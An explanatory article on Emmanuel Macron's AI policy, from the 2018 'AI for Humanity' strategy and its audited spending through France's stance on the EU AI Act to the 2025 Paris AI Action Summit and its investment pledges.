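# Emmanuel Macron's AI policy and the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

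## The 2018 strategy "AI for Humanity" and the Wired interview

Emmanuel Macron, President of France since May 2017, has directed the country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since March 2018, when he launched a national strategy called "AI for Humanity". In February 2025 he hosted an international AI summit in Paris. He has much more power over AI policy in France than in the European Union (EU). As president he can set a national strategy, find money for it and bring companies and researchers together. The European Parliament and the member states negotiate EU laws, including the AI Act, and Macron represents one of the 27 governments.

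Macron's constant aim has been technological sovereignty, the ability of a country or of Europe to use and develop key technology without another state being able to cut off access. That ability depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. In recent years much of the debate has been about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. In 2018 it was about data, researchers, and algorithms that sort job applicants, patients and borrowers.

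### The Villani report and the strategy of March 2018

Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, laid the groundwork for the strategy. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave him six months, from September 2017, to develop a plan for France and Europe. *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018) starts from a concern about independence. It argues that because digital markets are global, the countries that lead in AI will take much of the value from the industries AI transforms and control the resulting systems. The United States and China were ahead and investing far more than Europe, which Villani thought was already a "cybercolony" in many respects. He did not trust markets to correct this and wanted the state to act, though not by trying to create a European Google.

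Villani proposed that the state concentrate on health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. He put data first because a handful of very large companies got most of the benefit from it. He wanted firms to pool their data with the state as a trusted third party, and he thought public authorities could sometimes order companies to open data of public interest. For research, he asked for a network of interdisciplinary institutes with little paperwork and large salary top-ups, a supercomputer for AI, and at least double the pay for early-career researchers. He also wanted France to triple the number of people it trained in AI within three years.

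Under the ethics proposals, certified public experts would audit algorithms, and they would not always need the source code. To test a recruitment site for sex discrimination, for example, they could submit a very large number of CVs from men and women with the same careers and compare the interviews and salaries offered. Developers would also have to assess the risk of discrimination in their own systems, much as European data protection law already required some of them to assess privacy risks.

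Macron presented his strategy on 29 March 2018 at the Collège de France in Paris, at the end of a day of debates. Cassard (2019) recorded the debates for the college in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*. According to Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy*, Macron told the audience that the AI revolution "won't happen in 50 or 60 years" but was already under way. The strategy had four strands: research and higher education, open data, support for the industries that AI would affect most, and ethics.

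The French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Innovation put the strategy's budget at €1.5 billion of public money over the five-year presidential term. Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* lists another €500 million in private funding. Most of the public money came from redirected ministry budgets and existing investment funds, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), an audit by the Cour des comptes, the court that examines French public spending. This let the government make announcements and start work quickly, but it also made the spending very hard to track afterwards.

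### The Wired interview

Two days after the speech, the American magazine Wired published an interview with Macron by its editor, Nicholas Thompson. The interview is a better guide to the reasoning behind the strategy than the budget is.

Macron's case for investing in AI began with values. Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) reports that he thought Europe differed from the other big players on matters such as privacy, so it mattered who won the race. He wanted France to develop a different approach that joined mathematics to the social sciences and philosophy. He also thought that no country could stay out of the coming change, and that it was sensible to be at its forefront "to better understand it and deal with it". This view underlies a recurring argument in his later policy that a country must take part in the AI revolution to have a say in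 its rules.

The argument that a country needs its own AI industry to influence the rules is stronger for some rules than for others. Whoever builds a system decides its default behavior and training data, so a country that only buys such systems has little influence over either. But laws can bind foreign companies even where there is no domestic rival to them. In the spring of 2018, the EU was about to apply its General Data Protection Regulation to American companies it had no rivals to. In the interview, Macron also expected the internet giants to set up legal entities in Europe and submit to European rules, according to Mawad's (2018) Bloomberg report, *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says*. A large market therefore gives a say in the rules too, but the interview left open how much say it gives without a strong industry.

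Macron was blunter about the risk to democracy than most heads of government at the time. He told Wired that AI could jeopardise democracy and "totally dismantle our national cohesion". His example was health care, where the same medical records could transform treatment or serve private companies at the patient's expense. He said citizens would want to know what lay behind the algorithms that affected their lives, and would end up rejecting the technology altogether if the state could not show them that it was free of bias by sex or age. He therefore treated ethics as a condition of adoption rather than a brake on it. The one exception he allowed was a bias he had chosen himself, on citizens' behalf or in front of them. This exception shows what he meant by a European approach, in which some trade-offs in an algorithm are political choices that an elected government should make in the open.

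Macron therefore wanted publicly funded algorithms to be open. For private companies, he proposed pressure but no legal duty to disclose: "We will increase the collective pressure to make these algorithms transparent." He expected start-ups to win customers by explaining how their systems worked, which would push larger firms to follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces his promotion of openness in AI back to at least 2018 and links it to his search for a European "third way" between the United States and China. In that reading, openness serves industrial policy as well as democracy because it counters the concentration that has protected large American companies from challengers.

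Macron complained that the technology giants did not pay the taxes they should in Europe, leaving others to bear the costs of the disruption they caused. He also said they were becoming "too big to be governed", though he thought breaking them up would be an American problem.

Macron gave the conventional answer on jobs, that AI might destroy them in the very short run and create others elsewhere. He was "dead against" letting AI kill, because someone must always be responsible for the decision. He was objecting to machines that kill without human intervention, not to military AI in general. He named defence among the fields in which he wanted France to lead Europe, and his strategy gave defence more than a quarter of the planned budget.

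### From a climate-style panel to the Global Partnership on AI

Macron also wanted an international body to advise governments on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body through which scientists review climate research for governments. In December 2018, Canada, which held the G7 presidency that year, and France, which would hold it in 2019, announced plans for an International Panel on AI. They launched it in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with thirteen other founding members.

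The Global Partnership was looser than the climate panel on which it was modelled. The panel produces regular assessments that governments then approve, which gives its findings weight in negotiations. The Cour des comptes describes the partnership as supporting international expert work on trustworthy AI, the effects of AI on employment, data governance, and innovation and commercialisation, which are close to the themes of the Villani report. The plan gave France an early place in the international discussion of AI, but the resulting body lacked the authority that the comparison with climate science suggested.

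### What the money bought

The auditors could reconstruct the first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022, only roughly. The responsible ministries had kept no rigorous account of what they had planned, committed and spent, and for the private contribution the auditors could establish no reliable figure at all. Their best estimate, in millions of euros, is this:

| Area | Planned | Committed |
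|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education below the doctorate | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The state thus committed about five-sixths of what Macron had announced, and the broad strategy narrowed towards research, which received nearly half of the money. In April 2019 an international jury chose four institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur. They have 150 research chairs, and the national computing institute Inria estimates that in four years they funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and trained more than 13,000 people a year. But they did not get properly to work until 2021, and the jury's method excluded the University of Paris-Saclay, one of the country's main centres for AI.

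Villani's supercomputer, Jean Zay, opened near Paris in 2019 with a capacity of 16 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a million billion calculations a second), when the American machine Summit had 200. Extensions brought it to 37 by June 2022, but demand from researchers exceeded its capacity each time. The language model Bloom, from the research project BigScience, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3 of the same period, but nobody brought together the companies and the money to turn it into a product like ChatGPT. This case, perhaps the most telling in the audit, suggests that France was weaker at turning research into products than at the research itself.

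The strategy did worse on talent and training. The effort to attract researchers from abroad fell short of its aims, and some of those involved blamed uncompetitive salaries, which Villani had wanted to double. The €128 million for higher education below the doctorate went unspent. Villani had also asked for a coordinator backed by about thirty specialists, but the coordinator got a very small team, mainly a single deputy, and had to deal with more than twenty other bodies.

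Health data was the showpiece of the open-data strand, but it soon raised concerns about sovereignty. In 2019 the government created the Health Data Hub to gather the health records of everyone treated in France and make them available for research, then put the platform on an American company's cloud. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, said nobody could fully rule out American intelligence services requesting the data. The government promised to move the platform to a European host within two years and missed the deadline. In January 2022, expecting a refusal, it stopped seeking the data protection authority's permission to hold a copy of the main national database. Researchers could still apply for data case by case, which might take more than six months. The government did not announce a tender for a sovereign host until July 2025, with a start planned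 for the summer of 2026. The auditors thought the dispute over the American cloud had crowded out any comparison between the actual risk and the medical benefits France was forgoing.

The government announced a second phase in November 2021, without first evaluating all of the first. Its main purpose was to spread AI through the economy. The state's share shrank from a promised €1.5 billion to just under €1.1 billion, of which it had paid out €289 million by the end of June 2025. Two-thirds of the budget went to research and higher education, up from less than half in the first phase. Support for companies adopting AI got only €10 million, or 1%. The planners had not foreseen generative AI, which produces text and images, and had to find €136 million for it after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The two phases together cost about €2.4 billion, a figure also given in a recent report by the Sénat,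 the upper house of parliament.

The government judges the strategy more favourably. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, says it has made France a "champion" of AI. The auditors' findings partly support this. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries, between September 2024 and September 2025, and stood third in the world for AI research and training. More than 1,000 French AI start-ups were active in 2025, twice as many as in 2021. It is hard to tell how much of this the strategy caused. A rise of eight places in a single year probably owes more to private companies, and to the way the index works, than to a programme that had spent so little. About a third of Villani's recommendations remained largely undone after seven years. Valentin, a member of the National Assembly,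 soon made the gap a political matter in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister for AI that compared the audit with the government's claims and the €109 billion of investment announced in 2025.

### What counted as a risk in 2018

Villani and Macron both took the dangers of AI seriously, namely discrimination, the loss of privacy, companies too powerful to govern, lost jobs, autonomous weapons, and citizens who stop trusting decisions they cannot understand. Neither included catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Villani knew of the idea but put it aside. In his summary, he contrasts "speculative considerations on the existential threats of AI" with the algorithms already present in daily life, and in his introduction he refers to the "myth" of the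 Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. He discusses how people can stay in control in his chapter on ethics, but his examples are police forces, banks and armies that act on a computer's predictions.

The press accounts of Macron's speech and interview go no further, and none of the strategy's four strands was for work on such risks. This was an ordinary position for a government in March 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, but it shaped the case for building first. Regulators can often find and correct a biased recruitment tool after it has gone on sale, so a country that builds first and settles the rules as it goes seems to risk little.

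## The dispute over the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

The European Commission had products such as biased recruitment tools in mind when it proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, in April 2021. The draft set duties according to the risk of each use. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner in charge of it, described the levels in *Artificial intelligence* (2023). Most applications carried no risk. The EU would ban a few, such as the scoring of citizens by their behaviour. High-risk software, such as programs that interpret X-rays, would need certification before use, as a new car model does. The high-risk group also includes software that sorts CVs, marks exams or assesses loan applications. Generators of text or images would have to meet transparency rules.

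The draft did not cover the models underneath such products. As these models spread, lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which the 2023 debate called "foundation models". Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, lists what negotiators agreed. Developers must supply technical documentation and a detailed summary of the content they trained on. If a model poses a "systemic risk", they must also attack it themselves to find its weaknesses, and follow rules on cybersecurity and energy efficiency. The law presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Fully open-source models get lighter treatment. In 2023 Macron objected far more to these duties for models than to the rules for uses.

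### From "invest like crazy" to the three-country paper

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put binding duties on the makers of foundation models. The same day, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, Macron shared the stage with Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral AI, a four-week-old company that had just raised €105 million. Mensch told him that the Parliament's text carried a strong risk of hampering innovation, according to French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023). *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) reports that Macron promised to "invest like crazy" in AI. He wanted loose regulation rather than none. The law firm Kramer Levin quotes him as saying that in the "worst-case scenario" Europe would invest much less than the United States and China, create no leading companies, and "decide to start with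 regulation".

By November 2023, the negotiations over the final text had turned to AI models, and Macron's position had become more specific. In a video message to a start-up event in Paris on 17 November, he said that regulation "must be controlled, not punitive" and that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023).

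France, Germany and Italy turned that principle into a proposal in a joint paper dated the next day, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The three governments wrote that the risks lay in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document listing details such as the number of parameters, intended use, known limits, and results of bias and security tests. A public body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could add them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the breaches. The governments also opposed stricter duties for the most powerful models.

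Fourteen AI specialists answered in Le Monde on 27 November. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) argued that even the designers of foundation models do not know precisely how the models work. Many companies build products on one model, so its faults pass into all those products. If the law covered only uses, those companies would carry nearly all the legal burden for faults they had not caused. The signatories therefore wanted independent experts to test models before release and regularly afterwards. They thought a binding law would also help European developers, because compliance would signal that their models could be trusted.

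This is a strong objection to Macron's distinction, because a law on uses works best when someone puts a product on the market for a known purpose. It is much less effective against a person who uses a general model for fraud or a cyberattack, where only the model's developer could have tested for the danger beforehand. Macron moved some way towards this view in 2026, when he backed the evaluation of frontier models.

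### Mistral and Cédric O

Mistral had an interest in the three-country paper, since foundation models were its whole business. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying, describes Mistral as a company of 22 employees with access to the top of the French state. Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state announce it the next.

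The criticism centred on Cédric O. He advised Macron on the digital economy from 2017, served as minister for digital affairs from 2019 to 2022, and became a co-founder of Mistral and its public affairs adviser in April 2023. The authority that polices conflicts of interest in French public life had barred him for three years from lobbying former government colleagues or holding shares in technology companies, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Press reports put the value of his Mistral shares at €23 million. PYMNTS reported that the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said in parliament that O and Mistral had influenced the government's position to weaken the law. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied the allegations and pointed to the authority's role in preventing conflicts of interest. In June 2024 the authority confirmed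 that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024).

Critics also accused O of changing his mind for money. As a minister in 2022, he had said "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. In May 2026, he told a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence under oath that his positions had not changed "one iota", because the rules he opposed were added to the text only after he had left government (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026). He still thought it made no sense to regulate a model by the computing power used to train it, regardless of whether it served weather forecasters or children. He said that nobody regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting people with them. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that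 a hammer does not decide where to strike.

Mistral's influence on French policy is hard to measure. Macron had tied Europe's influence to its industry since 2018, five years before the company existed, and Italy signed the joint paper although it had no leading AI start-up to protect. Lobbying probably explains the timing and detail of the French position better than its direction. The exemption would also have covered OpenAI and Google, which is hard to reconcile with an argument about sovereignty. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral and a deal to distribute its models. Green members of the European Parliament then asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

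### The Toulouse speech and the vote of February 2024

The Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on the Act on the night of 8 December 2023, setting binding duties for AI models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Three days later, in Toulouse, Macron called the law "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says*. He said Europe was very far behind the Chinese and the Americans, and risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". He added that the British would not face the same restrictions, and that if Europe lost leaders or pioneers because of the rules, it would have to revisit them.

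French officials spent January looking for allies to help them change the deal or even reject it. Bertuzzi (2024) explains why they failed. Germany's digital minister was isolated in his own coalition and dropped his reservations. Italy held the presidency of the G7, for which AI was a major subject, and did not want a row. Belgium, which chaired the talks among member states, asked them to accept or reject the text as it stood. The French government was also divided. The economy ministry was critical, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for the police. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 countries approved the law.

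The economy ministry said France had changed its position "because we have been heard". Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* lists what France obtained: regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk, and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede a law's articles. The definition of models with systemic risk did not change. These gains were small, and France's isolation better explains its vote. France had already gained more in December, when negotiators dropped most of the Parliament's proposed duties for models below the threshold and kept mainly transparency rules. Mensch called the final law "perfectly manageable".

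The argument inside the government continued after the vote. Two weeks later, the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, told an audience in Paris that Europe must innovate before regulating, because those who start by regulating an innovation generally have not mastered it (*Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub IA*, 2024).

### How well Macron's argument holds up

Macron's statements in 2023 amount to the following argument. Europe lags behind in AI and needs new firms to catch up. Compliance costs fall hardest on those firms, and Europe's rivals regulate less. Europe will therefore lose the industry, and with it any influence over how AI develops.

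Few people disputed the lag, but it began well before the AI Act imposed any duties, and the evidence makes a better case for investment than for lighter rules. After the Toulouse speech, Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, acknowledged that European firms had less access to venture capital than American ones, as ANSA reported. O told the inquiry in 2026 that money was the first obstacle to European sovereignty. In *Discours du Président de la République lors du troisième Sommet industriel européen* (2026), Macron says that about €300 billion of European savings leaves each year to finance the American economy.

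The point about costs is plausible, since a company of 20 people and a company of 20,000 may need much the same legal advice. But the strictest duties applied to models trained with an amount of computing power that start-ups could rarely afford. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold in March 2024. O's better point was that training powerful models will get cheaper, so a fixed threshold will catch smaller firms over time. The updates France obtained are a sensible answer to that. He was less convincing on costs. He could not remember which articles caused the trouble when asked, and Chatelain said nobody had been able to give the inquiry a macroeconomic study of what even the EU's older data protection law had cost business. When she remarked that the Act had not stopped Mistral from growing, he answered that Mistral was founded before the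 Act and that the real question was whether anyone could have founded it afterwards, on which there is no good evidence either way.

Vestager and Breton thought regulation would help new firms. Vestager said the Act "creates predictability and legal certainty", and Breton said start-ups needed that certainty to innovate. Firms do value certainty, but it depends on clear rules that arrive on time. O complained that companies could not tell which of several overlapping EU laws took precedence, and he thought this was worse for an entrepreneur than strict rules.

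Europe's rivals did regulate less, though the gap was narrower in 2023 than Macron suggested. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that China, Britain and the United States were all moving towards rules, and that President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that October. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which strengthened Macron's case. But the Act also binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so an American developer gains no advantage over Mistral there. Its advantage is that it can launch first in countries with fewer rules, while a young European company usually needs its home market from the start.

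When technology executives threatened to leave Europe over the bill, Breton replied that no company would do so, because the EU was the biggest digital market. The duties for models support his view of the EU's influence, because Europe imposed them on American developers without having an equal of its own. But market access lets the EU set conditions only for products that others choose to build, and the EU may become less willing to enforce those conditions if it fears falling behind. Macron was partly right about the risk to enforcement, and his own government helped to prove it.

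### What France asked for in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems (Euronews, 2025). Mistral was among them, despite Mensch's earlier verdict. A Commission spokesman answered that "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August.

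Macron had called for simpler rules at the Paris summit in February 2025. His government made its main request at a meeting on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, when the digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, backed a 12-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) quotes her as saying that the AI Act "now comes with too many uncertainties". Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, welcomed a postponement, according to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*. Spain and the Netherlands objected that a delay would weaken the safeguards before they had a chance to work, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*.

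France was pushing for a delay that the Commission had already included in a leaked draft of its proposal, which was due the next day. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) also gives practical reasons for a delay: technical standards were late, and some member states had not yet named their enforcement authorities. Without a delay, companies would have had to comply with requirements that were still unfinished.

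In January 2026 France wanted the EU to pass the urgent delay separately, to leave time for deeper changes to the Act, but other governments were sceptical, according to *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In February Macron told industrialists that Europe must be "a technological maker and not just a regulator" and should finish all its pending packages of simplified laws by the end of June.

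The EU adopted the AI package, the Digital Omnibus, as a single law, so France did not get the split it wanted. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, four weeks after Macron's deadline and six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and credit, four months longer than France had asked for. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review warns companies against reading this as a broad pause. The Omnibus also added new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

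The result is close to the reverse of what Macron wanted in 2023, when he asked the EU to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. The duties for models apply, but those for software that sorts job applicants, the kind of algorithm Macron wanted to make transparent in 2018, have been delayed. O told the inquiry that he regretted the delay, especially for AI products aimed at children. He was by then running a company that makes such products, and said the rules would not be good for his business.

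## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

Macron hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, a year after France voted for the AI Act, with India as co-chair. Britain had started this series of summits to deal with the risks of frontier models. Macron widened the agenda to include work, culture and the public interest, and he used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

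### What Paris inherited from Bletchley and Seoul

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park, in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or a failure to control them. The signatories, which included the United States, China and France, were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

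In *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the British chair, France also joined a smaller group of governments and companies, including Mistral, that backed cooperation on testing models. France accepted at Bletchley that some dangers come from what a model can do, which is hard to reconcile with its joint paper with Germany and Italy just over two weeks later.

The British government told Parliament that it had set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who had argued in Le Monde against France's position on the AI Act, led the report.

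The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. According to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments. Each was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. There was already reason to doubt such promises, because three of four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release had not given the British institute that access by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's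 *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Why France widened the agenda

The French organisers divided the Paris summit into five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was covered mainly under trust in AI. *AI Action Summit*, from the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, gives the aim as agreeing on scientific foundations, solutions and standards for more sustainable AI in the public interest. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, said the organisers did not want to talk only about risks when the opportunities were also real.

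There was a good case for a broader summit, because AI was already affecting jobs, electricity use and copyright, and most governments had not been at Bletchley. More of them took part in the preparations for Paris. The governance working group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups for seven months, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier.

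France also had a commercial interest in the change, since it wanted to sell sites for data centres and that would be harder at a meeting about catastrophic risk. The French newsletter cafetech complained in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* that the summit had become a vast promotion of France, stage-managed by the presidency.

### Whether safety moved aside

The clearest evidence is in the texts that governments signed. At Bletchley they described severe risks from frontier models at length, but the Paris statement has no such passage. Its signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the only specific danger they promised to keep addressing under the heading of trust and safety was the risk to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation.

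The Bletchley signatories said frontier developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through tests and evaluations, and planned to build up their own ability to carry them out. The Paris signatories mentioned neither testing models for dangerous capabilities nor the shared thresholds that 27 nations had promised in Seoul. They praised the two earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, without asking whether the companies had kept them.

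The plans for follow-up also changed. The Bletchley governments agreed to meet again in 2024 and to support an international network of research on frontier safety. The Paris signatories looked forward to a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on ethics, and conferences in China and Geneva. They also recommitted to a United Nations scientific panel on AI, which could in principle study severe risks, but they did not assign it that task. On all three points, the claim that Paris moved safety aside is correct, at least for the main text. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 were among the original signatories in Paris.

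Work on safety continued outside the summit statement. Bengio's group published the first full *International AI Safety Report* on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit. The report, to which about 100 experts contributed, covers the use of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as loss of human control. The experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was and how soon it might happen. The leaders in Paris did not mention the report in their statement, although an earlier summit had commissioned it for them. In the weeks before the summit, France also announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security.

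The Seoul commitments had mixed results. The British government kept adding companies to the list of signatories until 7 February 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Several large developers, including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, published their frameworks in the last days before the deadline or during the summit, which suggests that the deadline and the summit's publicity had some effect. By March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Mistral, France's leading developer and one of the original sixteen signatories, was not among them. Because the commitments were voluntary, no government could penalise a company for missing the deadline.

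### "Plug, baby, plug"

Macron closed the first day with a speech to investors, founders and ministers. In the transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he says little about rules, which he left for the next day's session with heads of state, and does not mention severe risks from frontier models. He promised to keep protecting copyright and children. The rest of the speech was a sales pitch, and he switched to English for most of it.

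Macron's main selling point was electricity. France gets most of its power from nuclear plants, which emit little carbon and run whatever the weather. He put the nuclear share at more than 75%, though in 2024 it was about two-thirds. He said France had exported 90 terawatt-hours in 2024 and so could supply data centres as well as its homes and factories. He contrasted this with the "drill, baby, drill" slogan of "a good friend" across the ocean, meaning President Trump, and said that in France "there is no need to drill, it's just 'plug, baby, plug'".

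A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses just under 9 terawatt-hours, so the exported surplus could power about ten of them. In January 2026 developers were seeking 28.6 gigawatts in France, according to the Ministère délégué chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). At full load that would take about 250 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times the surplus. Many of those projects will never go ahead, and few data centres run at full load, but Macron's claim fits the first wave of projects much better than all of them together. He also made connecting to the grid sound quicker than it is. Even the five "fast track" sites, the government's best, needed three to four years for a large connection.

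Macron admitted that France was usually too slow. He proposed a "Notre-Dame de Paris strategy", named for the cathedral that reopened in December 2024, five years after a fire. "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge and you deliver," he said. The government had identified 35 sites for data centres and would speed up their permits in the same way. He also urged European companies to buy European technology and called on the EU to simplify its rules, a milder position than his earlier attack on the AI Act.

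### Where the €109 billion came from

Macron had announced the total on television the evening before the summit. The largest pledges, as Piquard (2025), in *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés*, and Stargardter, in a list for Reuters, give them, were these:

| Investor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, through the fund MGX and partners | €30–50 billion | A data-centre campus |
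| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion by 2030 | A data centre at Cambrai, with related infrastructure and energy |
| Fluidstack | €10 billion in a first phase | A supercomputer |
| Digital Realty (US) | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
| Amazon (US) | €6 billion by 2031 | Cloud infrastructure, including over €1.2 billion already pledged in May 2024 |
| Apollo (US) | $5 billion at first | Energy for AI |
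| Iliad (France) | €3 billion | Mostly data centres |
| Bpifrance (French state investment bank) | €10 billion by 2029 | French AI companies and the use of AI |

Mistral promised "several billion" more for its own data centre south of Paris. The Emirates and Brookfield together account for 46% to 64% of the €109 billion headline figure, depending on how much the Emirates eventually spend. The low and high Emirati figures differ by €20 billion, so the pledges are less exact than the headline figure suggests.

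Macron described the whole €109 billion as private investment, foreign and French. That is broadly right, whereas the €1.5 billion of 2018 was a government budget. But some public money is involved through Bpifrance, which promised its €10 billion the same week and is also paying for part of the Emirati campus. It is unclear whether the €109 billion includes Bpifrance's €10 billion.

Macron also called the total "the equivalent for France" of Stargate, the $500 billion (€485 billion, by Piquard's conversion) data-centre plan that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX had announced in the United States in January. The United States has about five times as many people as France, so a French Stargate of the same size per person would cost about €97 billion, which makes Macron's claim accurate by population. France's GDP is a little over a tenth of America's, so the equivalent by GDP would be about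 €50 billion. Macron had announced twice that, so by this measure his claim understated the plan's relative size.

Stargate was a poor comparison for the investment Macron announced, because it was only one American project, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were each building on a similar scale. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French think tank, estimated that France would need five to six gigawatts by 2028 to have a tenth of American AI computing capacity, a share in line with the size of its economy. The group put the cost at €250–300 billion, more than twice what Macron had announced.

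### Delivery by late 2026

Nearly a year after the summit, the government had identified 63 suitable sites, and developers had secured 26 of them. Of the 13 developers that had announced projects at the summit or at the government's Choose France investment events, more than three-quarters had a site or were securing one. About a fifth of the capacity they wanted, 5.8 of 28.6 gigawatts, had both a site and a commitment from the grid operator to connect it later. The Ministère délégué chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique reported progress in sites and gigawatts but gave no figure for money spent.

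The Emirati campus is the best test of the Notre-Dame strategy because it is the largest project and had Macron's personal backing. MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia are behind it, and it will stand outside Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. In January 2026 it became the first project to use the accelerated grid connection announced at the summit, according to the grid operator RTE (2026). In June the developers hired the construction group Eiffage to build a substation and shared infrastructure for more than €120 million, according to Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026). That was about 0.25% of the campus's advertised cost of €50 billion.

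The environmental permits followed on 29 July and the building permit for the first phase on 28 August, about eighteen months after the speech. *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), the timetable published by the local authority Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, puts the start of work in September 2026 and delivery of the first phase in early 2028. Archaeologists were due to keep digging on part of the land until the end of 2026. This is quick for a site whose scale the regional environmental authority called "extraordinary", but slower than "you can plug, it's ready" suggests.

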